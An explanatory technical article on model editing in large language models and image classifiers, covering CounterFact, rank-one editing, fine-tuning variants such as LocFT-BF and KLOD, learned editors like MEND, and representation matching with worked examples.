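# Model editing in large language models: objectives, choice of layer, locality, and what an edit controls

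## What model editing is and what it changes in a language model

Model editing changes a trained neural network so that it behaves differently on chosen inputs and, ideally, the same on all others. Most of the research concerns editing single facts in large language models, for example to update the holder of an office or correct a wrong answer without retraining the network. Many papers use the term "knowledge editing" for these factual edits. Researchers have also edited image generators and image classifiers, and some edits target skills or behaviour.

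An *edit request* is the change that someone wants to make to a model. A standard example comes from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The prompt in its first record is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", referring to the French actress. The true answer is French, and the edit request is to make the model answer English. The new answer is deliberately false because a model gives a low probability, before the edit, to a claim that was absent from its training data. A high probability afterwards is therefore good evidence that the edit caused the change.

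Each record also holds prompts for testing the edited model. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, print the Darrieux record, and some of its prompts sort like this:

| Prompt | Wanted after the edit |
| --- | --- |
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | English |
| Danielle Darrieux spoke the language | English |
| The native language of Montesquieu is | French, as before |
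| Michel Rocard is a native speaker of | French, as before |
| Danielle Darrieux was born in | Unclear |

(In the dataset, an unrelated sentence about an album precedes the second prompt, which makes the test a little harder.) Montesquieu and Rocard are included because they share the answer Darrieux had before the edit. Meng and colleagues chose ten prompts per record about such neighbours because they reasoned that the network represents them much as it represents the edited subject, so an edit is more likely to affect them than to affect random facts.

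The last row is hard to judge because a native speaker of English can be born in France. *SWEA* (2024) shows that after this same edit, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed the prompt with London when the editing method was MEMIT and with France when it was GRACE. CounterFact tends to favor London because it scores free text by its similarity to Wikipedia articles about people who really have the new property.

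The *edit scope* is the set of inputs whose outputs should change because of the edit, and researchers define it differently. Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, include only the original prompt and its paraphrases. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, also include logical consequences. For example, after an edit that makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister, the answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" should change. Mitchell and colleagues also accept that the correct scope may be ambiguous, which seems right for Darrieux's birthplace.

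### The parts of a transformer that an edit touches

Nearly all of these language models are transformers. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector and then updates that vector layer by layer (GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in many editing experiments, has 48 layers). The vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is a *hidden state*, $h_i^{(l)}$, and Meng and colleagues write the update as

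$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which gathers information from the hidden states of this token and earlier ones. The term $m$ comes from the *MLP layer*, the feed-forward part of the block, which works on one token at a time. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the hidden state is a running sum, known as the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The Darrieux request is to raise the probability of English and lower that of French.

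Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the end of "Danielle Darrieux" is the same whether the sentence continues with "spoke the language" or "was born in". An edit that changes this hidden state affects both continuations, and only the later layers can distinguish between them. This probably helps explain the answer London. Many methods edit at this point because Meng and colleagues found that, at the last token of the subject's name, MLP layers in the middle of the network had a large causal effect on the answer. The *decisive token* is the token whose hidden state a method edits.

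### Why an MLP matrix can work as a store of keys and values

An MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x).$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input after normalisation. The first matrix expands $x$, typically to four times its length. Then $\sigma$ shrinks or zeroes many of the entries, and the second matrix returns the result to the original length. In a typical transformer, these feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters.

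The output of this arithmetic can be written as $\sum_j \sigma(x \cdot k_j)\,v_j$, where $k_j$ is a row of the first matrix and $v_j$ is the matching column of the second. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each row detects a pattern, and that its score, $\sigma(x \cdot k_j)$, sets how much of the matching column enters the output. To test this, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 rows in a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every sampled row. One row in layer 13 responded to text ending in a time range, and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

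The evidence that the columns hold answers is weaker. If a column stores a prediction, its top-ranked word should match the word that followed the passage that most strongly activated its pair. In the lower ten layers it almost never did, and in the upper layers the match rate rose to only 3.5%, though that is far above the chance rate of 0.0004%. A typical input also activated hundreds of pairs per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from every individual column's prediction. So probably no single column contains "French" for Darrieux. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer.

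Meng and colleagues treat the whole second matrix, rather than its single columns, as a map from keys to values. They and most editing papers call the entire vector entering $W_{proj}$ the *key* $k$ and the vector leaving it the *value* $v$, so one key contains all of Geva's scores for one token. These are different from the keys and values in attention. Many recent models use a gated MLP with a third matrix, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. The last matrix in a gated MLP still maps one vector to another, so its input and output can also be treated as a key and a value.

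That any matrix can store such pairs is an old idea in neural networks, and Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, give the simplest case. Suppose the keys all have length one and are at right angles to each other, and set

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}.$$

Multiplying $W$ by $k_j$ returns exactly $v_j$, since every other term contains a product $k_i^{\top}k_j = 0$. To give an existing key $k_*$ a new value $v_*$, add one more term:

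$$W' = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}.$$

Now $W'k_* = v_*$. The output for any other key $k$ changes by $(v_* - Wk_*)(k_*^{\top}k)$, which is zero when the two keys are at right angles and grows as they overlap. Real keys do overlap, and the key for "Darrieux" in a reworded sentence is close to the original key, so the edit carries over to the rewording, as it should. If the key for "Montesquieu" also overlaps with the original key, his value shifts too. Rank-one editing, the method of Meng and colleagues, refines this update to account for the typical overlaps.

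### The objective, and what people measure afterwards

Most editing methods solve some version of one problem. Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $\theta'$ the new ones:

$$\min_{\theta'}\; L_{edit}(\theta') + \lambda\,L_{preserve}(\theta').$$

In the Darrieux example, the edit loss could be $-\log p_{\theta'}(\text{English} \mid \text{prompt})$, which falls as English becomes more probable. It could instead be a distance between two internal states, such as the hidden states at the edited input and at another input that the network should treat the same way. The second part, the *preservation term*, penalises changes on inputs outside the edit scope. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger $\lambda$ favours preserving old behaviour over learning the new behaviour. Bau and colleagues instead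 multiply the edit loss by $\lambda$, so a larger value has the opposite effect.

Some formulations make one of the two parts a strict condition. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as minimising the edit loss while keeping the output on every unrelated input unchanged. Rank-one editing instead requires the new association to hold exactly, and disturbs the others as little as possible.

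Papers on model editing commonly use three measures, and *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives typical definitions. *Reliability* is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edit prompt. *Generality* is how often it gives the new answer to rewordings of that prompt. *Locality*, which many papers call specificity, is how well the edit preserves the model's behaviour outside the edit scope.

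The basic objective controls these three properties unevenly. An edit loss on one prompt directly optimizes reliability. Unless the designer adds rewordings of that prompt, generality depends on how the network happens to represent them. For locality, the preservation term covers only the sampled inputs, and nobody can sample every input.

Meng and colleagues' results on GPT-J show that an edit can score very differently on different measures. They trained one layer on each new answer with no preservation term. The new answer then became more probable than the old one on 100% of edit prompts and 96.6% of rewordings, but the correct answer was more probable than the new one on only 10.3% of neighbour prompts, down from 83.0% in the unedited model. When they capped how far each weight could move, the neighbour score recovered to 78.6%, but the score on rewordings dropped to 47.9%.

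CounterFact uses a lenient standard. It counts an edit as a success when the new answer, English, is more probable than the original, French, even if a third word is more probable than either. Salehoof and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires the new answer to be the model's top choice. The gap between scores under these standards is one reason for later doubts about reported success.

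The objective above handles a *single edit*. A *batch edit* solves for one weight change that covers many requests, and its scope is the union of their scopes. *Sequential editing* applies requests one after another, each starting from the weights produced by the previous edit, so earlier edits become part of the behaviour that later edits must preserve. Wang and colleagues consider the sequential setting harder. Rank-one editing inserts one fact at a time, while its successor MEMIT can make thousands of edits at once.

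### Families of methods and their history

Methods fall into five families, with some overlap:

- Training on the answer runs ordinary gradient descent on the edit prompt and the new answer, usually with some limit on the change.
- Learned editors are auxiliary networks that take the training gradient for one correction and output a better-behaved weight change.
- Representation matching changes the weights so that the internal state for one input becomes equal to the state for another.
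- Locate-then-edit methods choose a token and layers, compute the hidden state that would produce the desired output, and solve for a weight change that yields it.
- External memory with a gate leaves the original weights alone, stores the edits separately, and uses them only when a classifier or distance test judges that an input is in scope.

Surveys disagree about where model editing starts. Wang and colleagues begin with Bau and colleagues, who in 2020 rewrote one layer of an image generator so that it produced churches with treetops in place of tower tops. Salehoof and colleagues credit Sinitsin and colleagues, who in the same year trained networks so that they could later be corrected with fewer side effects. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, applied the image-generator method to classifiers and used a single example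 to make a network process snowy road as it processed ordinary road. Also in 2021, De Cao, Aziz and Titov, in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, trained an editor to update facts in language models, and Mitchell and colleagues scaled that approach to models with more than 10 billion parameters. Rank-one editing and MEMIT followed in 2022. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) still uses the CounterFact dataset, which has stayed in use longer than the models it was built for.

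### Why edit at all

The usual argument against retraining is that it takes too much compute, whereas a rank-one edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics card. Santurkar and colleagues add that collecting new training data is slow and indirect. If a classifier has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them, the standard remedy is to collect photographs of cows elsewhere, but networks pick up unintended rules even from carefully curated data. Training on one corrected example takes little compute, but Mitchell and colleagues report that it tends to overfit, with failures of both generality and locality.

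Supplying the fact in the prompt is a more serious alternative to changing weights. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gives a prompt that changes Darrieux's mother tongue to English without changing any weights. The prompt lists invented facts about other people's languages, each with a completed example, and then states the new fact about Darrieux. Deleting the text undoes the edit. However, the text has to accompany every query, and models do not always follow it. Mitchell and colleagues raised the second problem in their 2022 paper on memory-based editing, but their evidence came from models of 2020 and 2021. Current models probably follow their prompts more closely, so this part of the case for changing weights is weaker than it was.

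Meng and colleagues presented rank-one editing as a tool for studying how a network stores facts, and wrote that they did not intend it as a practical method for large-scale training.

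## Editing by training on the desired answer

The most direct way to edit a model is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on the new answer. For the Darrieux request, the training example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" followed by "English", and the loss is usually cross-entropy, as in the model's original training. Fine-tuning requires no theory of where the network stores the fact, but the loss has no term for any other prompt.

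### Cross-entropy and its gradient

For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the network computes a score $z_v$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. If $y$ is the token for English, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_v e^{z_v},$$

and its gradient with respect to the logits is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v \quad \text{for } v \neq y.$$

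A training step therefore raises the logit of "English" and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The logit of "French" falls the most at first because "French" was the likely answer. For an answer of several tokens, the loss is the average over the token positions, and the model predicts each token from the prompt and the correct earlier tokens.

The gradient would vanish only at $p_y = 1$, which softmax never reaches while the logits are finite. The loss therefore keeps falling as the probability rises, long after the answer has changed. Suppose the probability of "English" is already 0.99. Raising it to 0.999 does not change what the model prints, but it increases the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, from 4.6 to 6.9. That increase of 2.3 is half of what it took to get from an even chance to 0.99. The gradient shrinks along the way, which slows plain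 gradient descent. But many editing experiments use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so small gradients can still produce sizeable steps.

The extra movement matters because other prompts use the same weights. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is $\delta k^{\top}$, where $k$ is the key and $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output. As with the rank-one update, a training step therefore changes the outputs for other keys in proportion to their overlap with $k$, and moving the weights further changes those outputs more.

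Suppose, as a made-up example, that English and French are the only possible answers, and that half of any shift in log-odds for Darrieux carries over to Montesquieu. The log-odds of English start at −4.6 for Darrieux and −5 for Montesquieu. Training until the probability of English for Darrieux reaches 0.99 raises Montesquieu's log-odds by 4.6, to −0.4, so the model still answers French for him. Continuing until it reaches 0.999 raises Montesquieu's log-odds to about +0.75, and the model now answers English for him too. Real networks are not linear like this, but the example shows how stopping later can change the answer for a subject the edit was not meant to affect.

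### Training on all the edits together

Papers on model editing long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (ICLR 2026) that most of its poor performance came from how those papers implemented it. The earlier papers trained the model on one edit until it had memorised it, then moved to the next and never went back. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first and makes several passes, or epochs, over the whole dataset.

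Depth-first training can undo earlier edits because every edit changes the same weights and the loss for the current edit does not include the earlier ones. Yang and colleagues observed this by applying 1,000 edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, to Llama 3 8B in five groups of 200. At the end of depth-first training, 96% of the edits in the last group still worked, but only 51% of those in the first group did. After five epochs of breadth-first training, between 97% and 99% of the edits in each group worked.

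Over the whole set, changing only the order raised reliability from 75.3% to 99.7% and generality from 67.2% to 91.8%. The reliability of AdaLoRA, which restricts the update to low-rank matrices, rose more, from 3.8% to 90.5%. Two other variants, one that trains only on the last token of the answer and one that lets very few weights change, stayed near zero in either order.

Reordering did not reliably preserve the model's other abilities. Yang and colleagues measure capability as the average score on five benchmarks that include school mathematics, general knowledge and translation. For Mistral 7B, capability fell from 44.8 before editing to 18.1 after depth-first training and 15.6 after breadth-first training. Mini-batches helped much more, raising capability substantially but somewhat reducing generality. With a batch size of one, each step follows the gradient of a single edit, including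 noise specific to that edit. Averaging over a mini-batch cancels some of this noise.

Yang and colleagues then searched for the best weights to train. In each layer of three models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B), they tried five components: the entire layer, the attention part, the whole MLP, the MLP's up-projection matrix, and its down-projection matrix. For Llama, that meant 160 fine-tuning runs, each on 1,000 edits. Almost every location gave near-perfect reliability, so a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there.

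The locations differed in their side effects. Generality peaked in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, and was higher when larger components could change. Capability held up best with a single MLP matrix, particularly in later layers. The authors gave capability priority, reasoning that extra rewordings in the training data could repair generality. They chose the down-projection in layer 22 for Llama, the down-projection in layer 6 for Qwen, and the whole of layer 23 for Mistral. (Locate-then-edit methods choose their layers by other means.)

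The resulting method, LocFT-BF, combines breadth-first epochs, mini-batches and one chosen location. These are its results after 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, next to two locate-then-edit methods (MEMIT and AlphaEdit) and a learned editor (RLEdit):

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edits | – | – | 57.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 |
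| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 |

Across three models and three datasets, LocFT-BF's reliability was always above 98%, on average 33.7 points higher than the next best method's, and each edit took less than a second. Generality varied more, and was only 11.8% for Qwen on CounterFact, where the reworded prompts begin with unrelated text. In the largest test, Yang and colleagues made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5 72B and reached 99.8% reliability and 57.6% generality, while capability fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

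I would not read the whole lead over the other methods as a better update rule.

LocFT-BF revisits all 3,000 edits in every epoch, whereas methods that apply edits in sequence do not return to earlier ones. Yang and colleagues also tuned where LocFT-BF edits each model, but they kept the other methods' published settings except for batch size. When new edits arrive later, they propose adding them to the accumulated dataset and fine-tuning again, either immediately or after a small batch has built up. This is workable because each edit takes less than a second, but it requires keeping every past edit.

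### What cross-entropy leaves free

Yang and colleagues reported capability instead of locality because they considered benchmarks a more direct test of unrelated knowledge. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) reran LocFT-BF and also measured locality, as how often the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's on prompts outside the edit scope. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, locality was 1.9%. Capability fell from 62.1 to 41.9 in the same run, although Yang and colleagues had reported almost no loss for this model and dataset. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear. On ZsRE, locality was 51.2% and capability did not fall.

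Jeong and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective. Cross-entropy depends only on the target token's probability, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. If French was much more probable than Italian before the edit, nothing in the loss keeps it more probable afterwards. Over thousands of edits to shared weights, such changes in relative probability can add up.

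Their replacement, KLOD, has three terms:

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\ \operatorname{logit}(\alpha) - o\bigr) + \lambda_{nt}\,D_{KL}(q_0 \,\|\, q) + \lambda_{prefix}\,D_{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p).$$

In the first term, $o$ is the log-odds of the target token and $\operatorname{logit}(\alpha) = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. This term becomes zero once the target's probability reaches $\alpha$, which is 0.85 in the main experiments (log-odds of about 1.7). Below that probability, the term's gradient on the logits points in the same direction as that of cross-entropy but does not shrink as the probability rises.

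The second term compares the distributions over all tokens except the target, rescaled to sum to one, before the edit ($q_0$) and after it ($q$). Suppose the original model gives French 90%, Italian 5% and English 1%. When English reaches 85%, this term favours 13.6% for French and 0.8% for Italian, which keeps their old ratio. A penalty on the full distribution would pull English back towards 1% and work against the edit. The third term compares full distributions, but only at positions inside the prompt, where no prediction needs to change.

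Jeong and colleagues compared KLOD with LocFT-BF at the same layers, again with 3,000 edits. Reliability exceeded 99.5% in every case:

| Model and dataset | Generality: LocFT-BF | Generality: KLOD | Locality: LocFT-BF | Locality: KLOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 55.8 | 47.4 | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | 89.2 | 86.9 | 51.2 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CounterFact | 55.2 | 68.1 | 8.1 | 29.5 |
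| Qwen2.5 7B, ZsRE | 88.6 | 87.9 | 68.7 | 78.5 |

The threshold $\alpha$ sets the balance between generality and locality. For Llama on CounterFact, raising it from 0.85 to nearly 1 increased generality from 47.4% to 62.4% but cut locality from 44.8% to 19.5%. Below about 0.4, edits did not succeed reliably. A stronger edit thus changes the answers to more rewordings of the edit prompt and to more unrelated prompts, as the overlap between keys would suggest.

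Still, the excess push is only part of the explanation. When Jeong and colleagues kept the threshold but removed both preservation terms, locality on CounterFact was 2.0%, hardly better than with plain cross-entropy. Restoring the term for non-target tokens raised it to 41.3%. With that term but plain cross-entropy instead of the threshold, locality was 26.8%. So the threshold improves locality considerably, but only when a preservation term also limits changes to the other answers.

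The errors support the same conclusion. With the threshold alone, 98% of predictions outside the edit scope changed, but only 19 of those 98 percentage points were changes to the edit's own new answer, as in the Montesquieu example. The other 79 points may include changes to answers from other edits among the 3,000, which the count does not separate.

KLOD's preservation terms use only the edit prompts and their answers, not unrelated prompts, so they improve locality indirectly. This probably happens because a weight change that preserves most of the output distribution on thousands of edit prompts is less likely to change predictions on similar prompts. The objective does not guarantee this, and on CounterFact more than half of the predictions outside the edits' scope still changed. On ZsRE, the benefit lasted at larger scale, with locality after 150,000 edits at around 60% for KLOD and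 around 30% for LocFT-BF.

### Learned editors

An older approach keeps the loss for each edit unchanged and trains a second network to correct the gradient. The best-known example is MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. The gradient for a 10,000 by 10,000 weight matrix has 100 million entries, too many for a small network to take as input. But for one token, that gradient is the product $\delta k^{\top}$, so the vectors $\delta$ and $k$, with 20,000 numbers in total, specify it completely.

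MEND's editor network takes $\delta$ and $k$ and outputs two new vectors, $\tilde\delta$ and $\tilde k$. The edit is then

$$W' = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde k^{\top},$$

where $\alpha$ is now a learned step size, and the products are summed when there are several tokens. The change has low rank because each token contributes a matrix of rank one. Replacing $k$ with $\tilde k$ is useful because it alters which other keys the edit overlaps with. The editor starts out passing its inputs through unchanged, so before any training it performs an ordinary fine-tuning step.

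To train the editor, Mitchell and colleagues repeatedly sample an edit, apply it, and compute two losses on the edited model. The edit loss is $-\log p(y' \mid x')$ for a reworded prompt $x'$ and its answer $y'$. The locality loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited models on a randomly chosen input. They use the gradients of both losses to update the editor and keep the language model's original weights fixed. This training explicitly optimizes for generality and locality. A later edit takes one step and needs only the prompt and the new answer.

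In 2021 MEND worked better than the alternatives on large models, though not always by much. When used to change how GPT-J continued a passage, it succeeded on 88% of edits and their variants, compared with 80% for fine-tuning, and raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) about a quarter as much. On an 11-billion-parameter question-answering model, MEND's success rate was 89% and fine-tuning's was 87%. MEND also succeeded less often when it made many edits at once. On a small model, its success rate fell from 98% for a single edit to 67% for 125.

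The locality loss does not always stop an edit from changing the answers to related questions. After an edit that made the model name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as the president of Mexico, it also named him as the vice president. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that their locality examples were too easy, because a random question rarely resembles the edit, so the editor got little training in telling similar questions apart.

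Later editors kept the basic design. MALMEN combines the changes for many edits by least squares instead of adding them up, and RLEdit trains on sequences of edits so that the editor can adapt to a model that has already changed. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *EMSEdit*, found that both perform markedly worse when training edits are scarce. They also found that the locality loss took 29% of training time for batch edits and 43% for sequential batches, partly because it requires running both the original and the edited model. Their editor takes several gradient steps per edit and replaces the locality loss with a penalty on the size of the weight change. This requires less computation but protects the model's other outputs less directly, since a small change in weights can still cause a large change in outputs.

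*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate editor, IBKE. IBKE applies the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep what is useful for the task and discard the rest of the input. It compresses the gradient vectors of all the tokens in the request into ten vectors, then uses these to adjust each token's gradient and set how strongly that token contributes to the weight change. Its training loss has an edit term on rewordings and related questions, a locality term, and a compression term that pulls the ten vectors towards random noise, so that retaining detail about the request increases the loss.

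Chen and colleagues trained IBKE on UniEdit, a dataset with about 207,000 training examples. Training took three to seven days on one or two graphics cards. On GPT-J and UniEdit's own test set, IBKE reached 95.9% generality, compared with 68.0% for MEND trained on the same data and 64.8% for fine-tuning. The measure is lenient because it accepts an answer token anywhere in the model's top five. IBKE's compression seems to account for only part of its advantage. In a separate test with editors trained on literature alone, the compression added more than 3.5 points of generality in nearly every other subject.

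IBKE did much worse on other datasets. On CounterFact, its generality was 58.3%, compared with 83.8% for rank-one editing, which needs no training edits. On MQuAKE, which asks questions that combine an edited fact with others, it was 56.3%. When Chen and colleagues added just 512 training examples from each of the three other datasets in their study, these scores rose to 85.3% and 95.1%.

Unlike the other methods, learned editors thus need a training set of edits, with rewordings or related questions and, in most designs, inputs whose answers should stay the same. IBKE's sharp improvement after so few extra examples suggests that the set must also resemble the edits people will later request.

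## Editing by matching the internal state of one input to that of another

Fine-tuning and learned editors both need the new answer, such as "English". Representation matching instead needs a second input, the target, and aims to make the edited input's internal state match the target's. This suits changes that are easier to express as a comparison than as an answer, such as processing snowy roads like ordinary ones.

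### The objective and its guarantee

Let $f_{\leq l}$ be the part of a network that computes the state after layer $l$, and $f_{>l}$ the part that turns this state into an output. For an edited input $x$ and a target input $x'$, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, minimise

$$\bigl\| f_{\leq l}(x) - f_{\leq l}(x') \bigr\|^2$$

over the weights. They call this aim output collision. If the distance reaches zero, the outputs are equal, because the later layers receive the same state:

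$$f(x) = f_{>l}\bigl(f_{\leq l}(x)\bigr) = f_{>l}\bigl(f_{\leq l}(x')\bigr) = f(x').$$

Training usually leaves some distance between the two internal states, and a small distance does not ensure similar outputs, because the squared distance counts every direction equally while the later layers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another. Even an exact match guarantees only that the edited network gives the same output for both inputs, and that output could be wrong.

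In a transformer, the state after layer $l$ is the whole set of hidden states, one for each token. Suppose an edit makes the hidden state at the end of "Danielle Darrieux" equal to the one at the end of "Agatha Christie". In later layers, attention at the end of the prompt also gathers information from "Danielle", whose hidden state hasn't changed, so the answers can still differ. They are guaranteed to be the same only if the hidden states match at every position that later attention uses. The match must also cover the whole running sum, not just the value that one MLP layer adds to it.

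The exception is after the last layer, where the network predicts the next token from the final token's hidden state alone, so matching that vector is enough to match the prediction.

### Vehicles on snow

Santurkar and colleagues tested the idea on VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. VGG16 is a plain chain of layers, and the state after each convolutional layer is a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image. To make the pair of inputs, the researchers took a photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand, and pasted a snow texture over it. The keys were the vectors entering the chosen layer for the snowy version, and the target values were the vectors leaving that layer for the original.

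They then tested the edited classifier on real photographs of vehicles on snowy roads. Its error rate fell for several kinds of vehicle, although the edit had used only one artificial image, of a police van. Fine-tuning on the same image with its label did not help. In a larger test with automatically altered images, edits made from three examples of one class often cut the errors on other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning typically caused more errors on those classes than it fixed.

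Santurkar and colleagues also found that matching the entire image worked better than matching only the altered region. They suggest that the unaltered regions constrain the edit, because the layer has to keep its old outputs there. The guarantee also requires matching everywhere.

### Four ways to reach a match

Brown and colleagues compared several ways of changing the weights. They differ in how much of the network may change and in whether the target stays fixed:

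| Variant | What training changes | Source of the target state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One layer | All of $W_l$ | Network being edited |
| All layers up to $l$ | $W_1, \dots, W_l$ | Network being edited |
| Direct low-rank change | $U$ and $V$ in $W_l + UV^{\top}$ | Network being edited |
| Rewriting | Only $U$ in $W_l + UV^{\top}$ | Original network |

Training every layer up to $l$ gives the most freedom, since it can alter how the network detects snow and roads. A direct low-rank change gives far less freedom, since at rank one it consists of only two vectors. Rewriting, which Santurkar and colleagues adopted from Bau and colleagues, sets $V$ in advance from statistics of the layer's usual keys.

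Brown and colleagues introduced the direct low-rank change to find out how much of rewriting's success comes from the low rank alone, and they concluded that much of it does. The comparison has a flaw, which they report themselves: their version of rewriting subtracted the mean from the keys, and the original does not. (All of these edits also tended to make the models less robust to unfamiliar images.)

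The difference in the last column of the table matters because it determines which states the edit can move. In the direct low-rank variant, both inputs pass through the edited weights, so training can bring their states together by moving either one. The objective for training whole layers has the same form. Rewriting records the target state once before the edit, then moves only the edited input's state towards it.

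### A worked example with two features

For example, a linear layer might have keys with two entries, one for road and one for snow. The edited input, a snowy road, has the key $(1,1)$, and the target, an ordinary road, has the key $(1,0)$. Before the edit, the weight matrix $W$ is the identity, so each output equals its key.

If both inputs pass through the new matrix $W'$, the objective becomes

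$$\left\| W'\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} - W'\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \right\|^2 = \left\| W'\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} \right\|^2 .$$

This requires the second column of $W'$ to be zero, but the first can be anything. Removing the snow feature solves the problem, and both roads then give $(1,0)$. The zero matrix also solves it, but gives $(0,0)$ for every input, destroying all the information in the layer.

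Plain gradient descent starting from the identity finds the better solution, because the gradient never changes the first column. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, would slowly shrink that column too, and the loss would not counteract this. Brown and colleagues used a small weight decay, but they also monitored accuracy on validation images and kept the weights that scored best, so they would have rejected a total collapse.

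Freezing the target at $(1,0)$ rules out the zero matrix. The output for the snowy road must now change by $(0,-1)$, and the smallest change to the weights that achieves this, by the sum of squared entries, is

$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ -0.5 & -0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The snowy road now gives $(1,0)$, as intended, but because the two keys overlap, the edit also moves the ordinary road from $(1,0)$ to $(1,-0.5)$. The two inputs therefore have different states in the edited network. The guarantee is instead that the edited network's output for the snowy road equals the *original* network's output for the ordinary road. The edited network's output for the ordinary road may now be wrong.

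To prevent this, add the condition that the target input stays where it was. The two conditions together leave only one possible change:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the matrix that removes the snow feature. It solves the problem for both roads, but a third input, such as a ski slope with the key $(0,1)$, loses its whole state:

| Solution | Snowy road | Ordinary road | Ski slope |
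| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | $(1,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| Both may move: zero matrix | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Target frozen | $(1,0)$ | $(1,-0.5)$ | $(0,0.5)$ |
| Target frozen, and target input kept in place | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |

Protecting the ordinary road thus doubles the damage to the ski slope. No preservation term for this layer can avoid the loss, because a linear map that gives $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ the same output must send their difference, $(0,1)$, to zero. In a real layer, the key for a ski slope would also contain features such as mountains or skiers, which the layer could use to keep its output distinct. Still, the closer an unrelated key lies to the difference between the edited key and the target key, the harder it is to protect.

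### What a match transfers

When an edit makes the internal state for one input match that for another, everything the later layers compute from that state carries over. This is why an edit made with a single police van also helped with other vehicles. The edit changed how the network processes snow on a road and left the layers that tell vehicles apart unchanged.

The edit needs no label because its target is the model's internal state for another input. Santurkar and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text. A piece of paper with the word "iPod" on it could make CLIP classify household objects as iPods. They used a single image to match the state for the written word to the state for a blank patch, which corrected all of these errors in their test. Fine-tuning on one labelled image corrected many of them, but it could also make the model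 associate the word with that image's class or become worse at recognising real iPods.

Researchers still use labels to choose the settings. Santurkar and colleagues picked the layer and other settings by accuracy on validation images, and Brown and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose learning rates and decide when to stop. The objective itself does not measure whether matching at one layer will be more useful than matching at another.

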